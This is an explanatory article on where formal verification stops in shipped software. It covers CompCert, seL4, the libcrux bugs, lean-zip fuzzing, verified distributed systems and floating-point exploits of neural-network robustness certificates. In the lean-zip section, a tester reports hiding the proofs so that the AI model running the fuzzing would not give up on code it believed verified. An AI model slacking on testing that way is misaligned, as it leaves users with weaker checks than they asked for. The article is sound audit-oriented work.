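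### What CompCert users still trust

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) searched everything outside the proof for ways CompCert could still generate wrong code.

Monniaux and Boulmé examined CompCert's formal model of C, which has to match the C that programmers have in mind. CompCert once mishandled a program with two arrays called `t`, a global one of three bytes and a local one of four. Right after declaring the local `t`, the program declared an array `s` with the same size as `t`. Under the C standard, `t` here refers to the local array, but CompCert used the global one and made `s` three bytes long. The model of C also assumes unlimited memory, so in the model a program's request for more memory always succeeds. In theory, an optimization could rely on this assumption and remove the program's check for a failed request, although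 Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

The formal model of the processor has caused more trouble. Some of the instructions that CompCert generates are shorthand, which unverified code later expands into several real instructions. The formal model has to list every register that the expansion overwrites, and on three processor families the list was incomplete. This apparently did no harm, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the registers missing from the list. But if a developer had added a common optimization that leaves a function's return address in one of those registers, the optimization's proof would have succeeded and the compiler would have generated wrong code.

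An extraction tool translates CompCert from Rocq into the programming language OCaml, and an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the program that people use. Nobody had verified either tool. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that made CompCert generate wrong code, but they note that CompCert may be the only major project to use extraction, so extraction gets little testing.

CompCert also calls algorithms written directly in OCaml, for instance to decide which values to keep in registers. The proof does not assume that their answers are right, and CompCert can check an answer before using it. A risk remains because a Rocq function always gives the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function may not. Monniaux and Boulmé demonstrated this with a function that returns a counter and raises it by one at each call. One can prove in Rocq that two calls give equal results, but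 the extracted program compares two different numbers and returns false. This would matter only if CompCert called an algorithm twice on the same input and depended on equal answers. Monniaux and Boulmé think this unlikely but could not rule it out.

The final stage of CompCert prints the generated instructions as text, using separate code for each instruction. One version printed "nand" as "and". For two bits that are both 1, "nand" gives 0 and "and" gives 1. The bug went unnoticed because CompCert rarely uses the instruction, until random test programs exposed it. A worse bug made CompCert produce wrong code, without warning, for copying blocks of memory on four processor families.

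An outside assembler and linker then turn the text into an executable file. AbsInt's *Formally verified compilation* describes Valex, an optional tool that checks this step for some processors by comparing the instructions in the executable with CompCert's output. AbsInt sells both CompCert and Valex.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs in the verified parts, and most of the bugs they did find were in the code that expands and prints instructions. Extraction and the calls to outside algorithms had caused none, although academic researchers pay much more attention to them than to the printing code. Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing the printing code systematically, which is ordinary software engineering.

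### Six CPU-years of random programs

The best-known test of CompCert used Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior. The testers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differed, at least one compiler had a bug.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs, found in 11 compilers over about two and a half years. Every compiler tested sometimes generated wrong code without a warning, including earlier versions of CompCert, whose wrong-code bugs were in its unverified front end. In one case, CompCert compared −1 with 1 as if −1 were a huge positive number, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover conversions like this one.

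By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs, despite about six CPU-years of trying. All the other compilers had bugs in their middle stages, where optimization happens, but Csmith found none in CompCert's.

The Csmith result is strong evidence that CompCert's proof prevented real bugs, because the same test found bugs in every comparable compiler. It is much weaker evidence about the unverified parts, because Csmith mainly tests the middle of the compiler and is poor at finding departures from the C standard.

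Csmith later found cases where newer versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error, as a CompCert developer acknowledged in a reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These bugs annoy users but don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds.

### Whether a short list of assumptions is a strength

The seL4 Foundation introduces its list of assumptions by saying that "assumptions are not limitations or problems". It argues, as Klein does about the C code, that reviewers can concentrate on a few small, specific items.

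If this is right, bugs should turn up in the listed items and not in the verified code, and they do. The seL4 Foundation reports no failures of functional correctness in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. It also found small defects over that period in every class of unverified code within the verified versions, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware. Monniaux and Boulmé found the same pattern in CompCert, which has different developers and uses a different proof assistant. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that checking the listed items is worthwhile.

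However, the count of zero defects in verified code is less impressive than it sounds. The theorem rules out departures from the specification as long as its assumptions hold, and when an assumption fails, the defect is blamed on the assumption. According to the release notes, the 2024 cache bug "breaks functional correctness", but it apparently isn't counted because cache management was never part of the proof, even though the bug can leave a user's old data readable.

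The items also differ greatly in size. One is 340 lines of assembly, which a good engineer can review in a few days. Another, "the hardware works correctly", covers an entire processor, whose design the customer usually can't inspect. The DMA item grows with each device added to the product.

Even a good list can miss an assumption, as happened with the C rule about pointer types. Publishing an assumption also doesn't guarantee that anyone examines it. Klein and colleagues named cache management as an assumption in 2009, yet the cache bug lasted from version 4.0.0 until July 2024. The Foundation's argument is sound, but it depends on someone continuing to check the listed assumptions.

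### An assumption table

An auditor can track these checks in a table with one row per assumption. "Nobody" is an acceptable entry under "Who checked it", and often the most useful one, because the product's builder can see from it what to do next. Each row should include the date of the check, because a check applies only to the version that someone examined. The last column should name a noticeable event, such as the addition of a new driver, after which someone should repeat the check.

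Here three rows are filled in for a product that runs on seL4, and the rest are left for the auditor:

| Assumption | Who checked it | How | When | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine code matches the C code | Sewell and colleagues for the original version; the builder for this product | Automatic comparison of the binary with the formal model of the C code | 2013, then after every build | A different processor, compiler or optimization level |
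| Cache operations work and do not disturb seL4 | seL4 developers | Manual review and tests | Bugs fixed in July 2024 and July 2026 | A platform on which cleared memory stays readable outside the cache |
| Devices with direct memory access never overwrite protected memory | Nobody, until the builder does | Proof for each driver, or removal of the device | Before release and after every driver change | A driver that gives a device the wrong address |
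| The assembly code is correct | | | | |
| The boot code leaves seL4 in a consistent state | | | | |
| The conditions for virtual memory are complete | | | | |
| The hardware matches its formal model | | | | |

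## Finding where the proof stops in a shipped product

seL4 and CompCert have lists of assumptions because their developers wrote them down. With most products, the auditor has to find the verification boundary, the line between code covered by proofs and code that is not, by reading source files and build settings.

Suppose the company wraps the spending guard in a small program that reads payment requests, sends each amount to the guard for approval, and forwards approved requests to the bank. The wrapper stops reading a number at a comma, so it sends "1,000" to the guard as 1 but forwards the original text to the bank. The guard records a payment of 1, and the bank pays 1,000. The guard works as proved, but the company still loses money because of a bug in the wrapper, which the proof doesn't cover.

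### Reading a release

The auditor starts with the source code and settings of the exact release in use and marks which files have proofs. Some projects make this easy. In Microsoft's SymCrypt, a widely used cryptographic library, an attribute called `verify` marks the Rust code that the proofs cover, according to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026). The proofs do not cover the interface through which C programs call that code.

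A count of proved functions can overstate how much of a product has been verified. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined an AI agent's proofs that the SHA-256 hashing code in a C library uses memory safely. All six proof files rebuilt without errors. But of the 11 proved functions, four only return an error code, five only call one outside function, and two pass their work to an initialization function. The proofs may be correct, but they don't show that the whole library uses memory safely.

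Next, the auditor checks whether every build checks the proofs. Many verification tools let developers accept a file without checking it to save time during development, and developers can easily forget to turn checking back on. As when testing a specification, the auditor can change the program so that it violates the specification. If the project's own build still succeeds, it didn't check the proof.

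Fast cryptographic code usually comes in several versions, called backends. A portable backend runs anywhere, and others use instructions that only some processors have. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system verified only the portable backend of RustCrypto's ChaCha20 cipher. The same system built a proof for the library curve25519-dalek. On November 29, 2026, RustSec, a database of vulnerabilities in Rust software, listed an arithmetic bug in that library's backend for AVX-512 instructions. An auditor should find out which backend the company's servers use and whether the proof covers it.

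Axioms can appear in the verification tool's libraries as well as in the project itself, because the libraries describe processor instructions and built-in operations, often without proof. The remaining place to check is the glue code, such as parsers, wrappers and error handling, which connects the proved functions to the rest of the product.

### Thirteen bugs in verified cryptography

libcrux, a library of cryptographic functions from the company Cryspen, shows what happens when users can't see the boundary. Cryspen's tool Hax translates the library's Rust code into F*, a proof language that passes most of the checking to an automatic solver. One of libcrux's packages implements ML-KEM, a standard way for two parties to agree on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. An early description on the package site Lib.rs called this package "formally verified using hax and F*", without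 qualification. A later one, reproduced in Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), limits the claim to certain parts of the code and two of the three backends.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a Cryspen library for encrypting messages. Nine were in unverified code and four in the specification and proof code.

One of the nine concerned byte order. Software can store a number too large for one byte starting from either end. If one program stores 258 as the bytes 1 and 2, a program that expects the opposite order reads them as 513. libcrux's backends handled byte order inconsistently, which affected an interface that performs ML-KEM in stages. The messaging app Signal used that interface in its post-quantum ratchet, which keeps replacing a conversation's keys. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* explains that working in stages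 helps because a sender can compute the first part of a ciphertext before knowing the recipient's whole public key. *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, Red Sky Alliance's summary of Kobeissi's paper, reports that decryption failed for users on several operating systems until a fix arrived.

One of the four errors inside the boundary was a false lemma. ML-KEM packs 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4095, into bytes. The lemma stated that every number the code unpacks fits in a single bit, so that it must be 0 or 1. A developer had apparently copied the one-bit version and left its bound unchanged. No valid proof of such a lemma can exist, but Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, a post from Kobeissi's firm that uses another name for Cryspen, traces how it got through:

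1. The build script listed the file as slow, and by default it accepted slow files without checking them.
2. The tactic that should have proved the lemma accepted every goal when F* ran in its "lax" mode.
3. No script or automated build in the project turned full checking on.

Cryspen's documentation nevertheless had "yes" under correctness for this file, while a comment at the top of the file gave its status as lax.

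Running the proofs would probably have exposed another of the four errors. ML-KEM shortens some numbers to d bits. To recover an approximation from the shortened value y, the standard rounds 3329·y/2ᵈ to the nearest whole number. With integer division, this means adding half the divisor first:

⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, which belongs in the formula for shortening. For d = 4 and y = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 104. Because the Rust code was right, a complete attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed, but the build accepted that proof too, without checking it.

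A third error left a required transformation out of the specification of encryption. The fourth was in the description of a processor instruction. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) reports that a function for multiplying x by y returned x times x. About five unproved axioms described the function as ordinary multiplication, and a setting hid the conflicting definition from the solver. Symbolic Software concludes that proofs for that backend depend on false axioms. This is correct, but the practical damage may be small. The axioms describe multiplication properly, so the proofs may still hold once someone corrects the definition. The running code uses the processor's real multiplication and never had the error.

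The same post shows how a boundary can exclude the functions users care about most. For ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures, the build checked 27 modules of arithmetic, encoding and type definitions, but accepted the top-level code for signing, verifying signatures and generating keys without checking it. With one set of parameters, a safety check in that unchecked code should have rejected any signature containing a value of 130,994 or more. A bug set the limit to 262,066, so the check never rejected anything, because the values can't exceed 131,072. Cryspen fixed the bug on March 4, 2026.

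### Kobeissi's failure types and audit

Kobeissi groups the bugs into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's summary describes. The examples below come from Symbolic Software's posts, including *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026):

| Failure type | Example |
|---|---|
| Processor-specific code behaves differently from its formal model | On ARM chips without SHA-3 instructions, substitute code computed wrong hashes |
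| Code that calls verified functions omits a check or mishandles an error | A message counter wrapped around to 0, so values that must never repeat did |
| The specification leaves out a rule that users need | Anyone could turn one valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one |
| Code that joins verified pieces contains a slip | A loop compared the previous row's count with the limit instead of the current row's |
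| The specification or proof is wrong | The lemma that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit |

The message counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped after about 4.3 billion messages, much like the C version of the spending guard. After that, an attacker could recover the text of messages.

Glue code can also fail far more often than that. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) examined code that connects libcrux to a library for secure web connections. Each signature this code handles consists of two 32-byte numbers. The standard encoding adds a zero byte before any number whose top bit is 1, which is about half of them, and the code rejected any number with 33 bytes. Both numbers fit in 32 bytes only about a quarter of the time, so the code rejected about 75% of valid signatures. A modest test with real signatures would have caught this.

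Kobeissi's audit method needs only a text editor and a command line:

1. Search the source for annotations that exclude code from translation, and the build scripts for modules accepted without full checking.
2. Compare the formal specification with the published standard, especially its constants, required steps and bounds.
3. Confirm that proof obligations reach the solver.
4. Compare the documentation and advertising with what the build really checks.

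An outsider can apply the method quickly, except for the second step, which requires knowing the standard. Searching only for unchecked modules would have found the file with the false lemma but not the wrong multiplication.

Kobeissi also checked Amazon's verified cryptographic code for the five types of gap and found the same types there. But Amazon states that its proofs cover only portions of its libraries, checks the proofs automatically on every code change, and keeps machine-readable records of what it has verified on which platforms. Such gaps are normal, and an auditor can use these records to look up the ones in Amazon's library.

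### The developers' reply

Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan (2026), replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* on February 12, a week after the first disclosures. Bhargavan wrote that libcrux was a young, partly verified library and that its guarantees covered only the verified modules. Users also had to trust the compilers, Hax, F* and the processor-specific code. Judging by HACL*, an older library that Bhargavan had worked on, bugs are more likely in the unverified code than in the specifications. The HACL* developers generated 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified code and added 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years they found errors in the specifications twice, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

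The reply answers the general charge that verified libraries still have bugs, but it mentions only two of the six bugs that were public by then: the wrong hashes on ARM chips and a wrapper that slightly weakened some signing keys. It leaves out the repeating counter, a missing check in hpke-rs that let an attacker make session keys predictable, the altered ECDSA signatures, and a crash on malformed messages. However, a Cryspen security advisory from the same day, reproduced by GCVE, covers the crash and credits Kobeissi with reporting it.

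Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software later published three errors in response: the false lemma, the wrong rounding constant and the missing transformation. Bhargavan's claim still holds if "verified code" means only the running code, because in all three cases the Rust code was right and the mistake was in the specification or proof. But Cryspen's documentation listed code as verified although the build had not checked its proofs. Bhargavan also said that all the code must be reverified before any change enters the project, which conflicts with Symbolic Software's finding that nothing enabled the slow checks.

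Independent evidence supports the running code. The blogger bshastry reports that about 10 million test runs comparing libcrux's ML-KEM with other implementations found no differences. But bshastry adds that Signal uses C code that further tools generate from the Rust, so the comparison is still worth running on that C code.

Advisory databases were slow to list the bugs. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side, Cryspen filed its own advisories with RustSec only in late March. Until then, a company that relied on automatic vulnerability scans could have missed the counter bug.

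### The dispute over Hax

Even when the checker runs, it checks the F* translation and not the Rust program. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) argues that the two can differ in ways that matter for security. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* reports that Hax makes 35 successive changes to a program and that its F* libraries assume 113 operations without defining them.

Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate the gaps. Each is valid Rust, passes ordinary functional tests and goes through Hax without a warning. They rely on four weaknesses:

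- **Overflow.** When a number grows too large for its type, Rust stops the program in test builds but lets the number wrap around in release builds. Hax models only the first behavior.
- **Assumptions.** A developer can write `assume!` followed by any claim. The line does nothing in Rust but becomes an axiom in F*. One program sets a bit that it should clear, then assumes that the bit is clear. After this contradiction, F* accepts any claim about the rest of the function.
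- **Undefined operations.** Hax's library doesn't define what rotating the bits of a number does. ChaCha20 rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places, and Kobeissi notes that a version using 15, 11, 7 and 6 would also pass.
- **Loops.** If the developer doesn't explain why a `while` loop ends, F* can prove nothing about what the loop does. ML-DSA uses such a loop to discard candidate signatures that would leak the secret key.

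F* fully accepted the programs for the first three weaknesses. The two programs with loops failed full checking for an unrelated reason, and Kobeissi says projects usually accept such modules unchecked.

The overflow program is the most worrying demonstration because the developer does nothing unusual. The `assume!` program is less worrying because it contains a false axiom that someone deliberately added, and an auditor can find the axiom with a text search. The rotation argument also depends on a weak specification. If the specification used the same undefined rotation with the right amounts, F* could not prove that rotating by 15 gives the same result as rotating by 16, and the faulty version would fail verification. None of the five programs shows a bug in libcrux, and Kobeissi grants that Hax does verify code with bounded loops and explicit limits on its arithmetic.

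Cryspen's statements already include Hax in the trusted base. Bhargavan named it in the reply, and a Cryspen blog post about Hax describes verification as stating what a system assumes about its dependencies and then checking the rest. The disagreement is therefore more about whether someone who reads "formally verified" would know that Hax is trusted than about logic. Other projects tell their readers directly, such as the Ethereum Foundation, which lists the program that translates code into Lean among the trusted components of one of its verification projects.

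Some of these problems have technical fixes. Kobeissi said the default for loops could be fixed in one line and told Hax's maintainers about it before publishing. For gaps that Hax's design makes unavoidable, the paper's companion post recommends translating from a later stage of Rust compilation, as the tool Aeneas does. Cryspen now ships Aeneas with Hax for proofs in Lean, so an auditor needs to know which version of Hax and which proof language a project used.

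### 105 million attempts to break lean-zip

lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. It does the same job as zlib, a very widely used C library. One of its main theorems, with shortened names, was this:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
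```

For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. Slides from Lean show that by June 2026 the developers had replaced the fixed one-gigabyte limit with one that the caller chooses.

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested the lean-zip library by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan describes first removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI model running the test, would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 attack files by hand. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found two bugs, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

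The first was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved any theorem about this part. An archive contains a field that gives the size of the compressed data, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive whose size field was set to several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because it needs 24 for its own records. The largest n that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and adding 24 to it wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and tried to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them, which could overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 released until then, and a small crafted archive could trigger it.

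A counterexample to the theorem would be data smaller than a gigabyte that comes back changed, or with an error, when the two functions follow their definitions. The archive bug isn't a counterexample because the theorem doesn't mention archives. It covers only the output of `compress`, and `compress` didn't produce the attacker's file. The runtime bug is in the trusted base and isn't a counterexample either. In Lean's logic, a `ByteArray` is a sequence of bytes with no memory address, so there is no neighboring memory to overwrite.

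Gopinathan's title is a little unfair, because Lean had proved only part of the program. But a company whose server crashes on a 156-byte file is harmed whether or not the proof covered the faulty code, and lean-zip's publicity had referred to proving "the code correct".

The clean result for memory errors is also weaker evidence for the theorem than you might expect from the number of runs, because Lean's design prevents most memory errors even in code without proofs. Claude credited that design in its assessment. Fuzzing that compares the original data with the decompressed copy would test the property the theorem covers.

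### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

The most systematic study of such boundaries is an older paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues tested three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several servers so that a service can survive failures. Their proofs concern the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are notoriously hard to implement. The interface code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, handles networks, disks and the operating system.

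| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A test of consistency contained an assertion that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make the verifier accept incorrect programs |
| Interface code | 11 | A crash while saving a snapshot could destroy stored data |

Of the 11 interface bugs, five involved communication, three involved disks and three involved resource limits. In one, Verdi separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check for these characters in users' text, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. In another, Chapar assumed a reliable network but used a protocol that can deliver a message twice, and the repeated message overwrote newer data. Nine of the 11 made servers crash or hang.

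The other specification bug shows that a program can pass verification without a feature its users expect. IronFleet's code ignored duplicate requests, as most users would expect, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature. They then added a comment to the source code saying so.

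Fonseca and colleagues searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, although mature unverified systems have many. However, one function generated from verified code crashed when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The function had called itself so many times that it used up the memory reserved for function calls. As with lean-zip, the proof still held because it did not cover memory use.

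These cases follow the pattern seen in seL4 and CompCert. The proved code in the three distributed systems, in HACL* and in lean-zip's compression functions held up well, and most of the failures were in code next to it. This may partly reflect where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and they warn against generalizing from three systems. But they also looked for protocol bugs and found none, which is evidence that the proofs worked. libcrux shows that a file labeled "verified" may not fit the pattern, which holds only for code whose proofs someone has run against a correct specification.

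An auditor can use the pattern to decide where to test. In a typical system from the 2017 study, the specifications, interface code and auxiliary tools amounted to only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts. It repeats and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and makes the operating system return errors, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. An auditor of the spending guard could likewise send amounts such as "1,000", "1e3" and "-50" to the wrapper, then compare what the guard recorded with what the bank received.

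## Checking neural network proofs against the arithmetic the network runs in

The wrapper around the spending guard failed because two programs gave different values to the same text. Proofs about neural networks have a similar weakness. Most describe a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after almost every step, so the two can give different answers for the same input.

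Suppose the company adds a neural network that labels each payment request "normal" or "fraudulent" before the request reaches the guard. A fraudster could try to flip the label by changing the request very slightly. The company might want a robustness certificate, which is a guarantee that the network gives the same label to every input within a stated distance of a given input.

### The Lipschitz check

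A classifier N turns a list of numbers x into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A certificate for x with radius ε states:

for every x′, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then N picks the same class for x′ as for x

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between x and x′, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. In an image of 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or every pixel to change by about 0.011.

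Lipschitz-based certification establishes this without trying every nearby input. Let i be the winning class and j a rival. The lead over j is m_j(x) = N(x)_i − N(x)_j. The certifier, the program that issues certificates, first finds a number L_j, called a Lipschitz constant, such that moving the input by a distance d changes this lead by at most L_j · d. It then issues the certificate if, for every rival j:

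m_j(x) > L_j · ε

Suppose the payment network scores a request 9 for "normal" and 7 for "fraudulent", and the constant L_j is 5. The lead is 2, and within a radius of 0.3 it can shrink by at most 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so "normal" keeps the higher score. If "fraudulent" scored 8 instead, the lead would be 1 and the check would fail. The network might still be robust there, because L_j is a worst case over all inputs and the lead may shrink more slowly near this one.

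The constant comes from the network's weights. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and the matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any input. Together, the norms limit how much the network can magnify a change. Certifiers can only approximate these norms, and an estimate that is too low can lead them to issue a false certificate. If the true constant in the example were 8, the lead could shrink by 2.4, and a certificate based on an estimate of 5 would be false.

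Many certifiers nevertheless use power iteration, which approaches the norm from below. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) showed that earlier, unverified certifiers could be exploited to give false certificates. They wrote their own certifier in Dafny and proved it correct. It approaches the norms from above and uses exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

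### Why computers disagree about sums

Neural networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Single precision, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 binary digits, and double precision, the 64-bit format, keeps 53. The number 2²⁴ + 1 needs 25 binary digits, so single precision rounds it to 2²⁴. The sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

therefore comes to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

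The order of the terms also affects the result. In single precision, 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 because the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added, but 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. A neural network adds up hundreds or thousands of products for each neuron, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and even the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together).

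Rounding can also break a property that looks obvious. SoftSign, a function used inside some networks, divides x by 1 + |x|. In real numbers, its output never falls as x rises. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in single precision. The output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003, because the computer rounds the divisor up before dividing.

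In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to show that a verifier's robustness claims can be false. They dimmed a test image until the verifier only just certified the network as robust for that image, then searched within the permitted distance for a second image that the running network classified differently. Different implementations of the same network make different rounding errors, so each implementation needed its own search.

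Their main target was a complete verifier, designed to recognize every robust input. It leaves no safety margin, so a tiny error near the boundary can make it wrong. The Lipschitz check is conservative and rejects many robust inputs, so its margin might be large enough to cover the rounding error.

### False certificates from a verified certifier

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this possibility on the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had verified. The certifier's proof covers only networks that compute in real numbers, as they had noted. Murray ran the three networks from Tobler and colleagues in single precision. The networks classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10).

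The first search was meant only to establish whether any false certificate exists. It found 30 for each of the three networks and stopped there. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, but they depended on the number format and rose to between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. A certificate for a change of a few hundred-millionths has no practical use, but the counterexamples show that the slack doesn't make the certificates sound.

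Murray then tested the certificates under the conditions a user would care about, with ordinary test images and the original evaluation's radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141. For each certified image, an attack program searched within the radius for another image that the running network would classify differently. It found none for any of the three networks. Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed both the margin by which the image passed and the conservatism built into the check, and in these normally trained networks they were far too small.

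In the third experiment, Murray altered the networks' biases, the constants that a layer adds to its results. The altered network adds a very large constant in one layer and subtracts its effect in the next. In real numbers the two cancel almost perfectly, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constants. In single precision, rounding the large values loses the small differences that decide the class, just as the 1 was lost when added to 2²⁴.

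The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40% before the change. The verified certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. Murray's search refuted 24 of those certificates by finding, for each, an image within the radius that the network classified differently. It also refuted 204 of the clothing network's certificates (2.5%) and 370 of the photograph network's (7.9%). These are minimum counts, because the search can miss counterexamples.

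This is more worrying for a company that downloaded its network than for one that trained its own in the usual way. Neither the accuracy nor the number of certificates would reveal that a downloaded network had been altered. For a company that trained its own, the second search offers some reassurance, although a failed attack isn't a proof. As Murray points out, the certificates for normal networks hold only because the rounding errors happen to be tiny, and the certifier never checks their size.

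### A check that allows for rounding

Raising the Lipschitz constant would not repair the check. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant is large enough. Murray keeps the constant for the exact network and adds two error bounds: E₁ for rounding at x itself, and E₂ for rounding at any input within the radius. Write m̂ for the lead that the computer calculates at x. The argument goes from the computer's arithmetic to exact arithmetic and back:

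1. The exact lead at x is at least m̂ − E₁.
2. The exact lead at any x′ within the radius is at least m̂ − E₁ − L · ε.
3. The lead that the computer would calculate at x′ is at least m̂ − E₁ − L · ε − E₂.

If the last quantity is above zero for every rival, the certificate holds for the network as it runs. In the payment example, the lead of 2 exceeds L · ε by 0.5, so the request stays certified only if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.5.

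To find the error bounds, Murray's certifier works forward through the layers:

D_k = α_k · D_{k−1} + β_k

D_k is an upper bound on how far the computed values after layer k can be from the exact ones. α_k is the most that the layer can magnify the error it receives, and β_k is the new rounding error it adds. The input has no error, so D₀ is 0. At each layer, the certifier also confirms that no number within the radius can grow too large for the format.

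The new check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches, and at the standard radii it certified nothing on the altered networks. On normal networks it certifies somewhat fewer inputs than the old check. A second version recovers some of the loss. Before deployment, it also runs the network in double precision and measures how far the single-precision values really are from the more accurate ones. These are the shares of test inputs that each version certified:

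| Dataset | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 kinds of character | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

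The loss is large only for CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers passing through a network, while L · ε grows with the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as large as the radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-character dataset, so rounding takes up much more of the available lead. The network's design doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-character network has the same design and loses about one percentage point.

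The check takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Preparing the norms for CIFAR-10 takes about 20 seconds, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. But the method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit because specialized AI hardware often uses 16-bit or even 8-bit formats, as Manino and colleagues note. The method also covers only fairly simple networks. Murray's theory leaves out smooth functions such as the sigmoid, whose computation introduces its own rounding, and the combined operations that fast hardware uses.

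Murray proved the theory in Rocq, adding only standard facts about spectral norms as axioms, but the certifier behind these figures is a separate, unverified program of about 2,000 lines of Python. When it ignores the network's rounding, it reproduces the verified certifier's results on the three original networks. Users depend on an audit for the new parts. Murray also wrote a simple program to run the networks one operation at a time, because the TensorFlow library turns extremely small single-precision numbers into zero. The paper extends the theory to that behavior, but the Rocq proofs don't cover it.

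A customer can therefore choose between a verified program that ignores the network's rounding and an unverified one that allows for it. For a network from an untrusted source, the unverified program seems better, since Murray has shown how to exploit the rounding that the verified one ignores. In either case, the auditor should ask which program issued the certificate and which program will run the network.

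### Certificates for a different computer

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two properties that are often both called "soundness". A verifier is theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the network in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce, including outputs that differ between runs because the hardware adds numbers in a different order.

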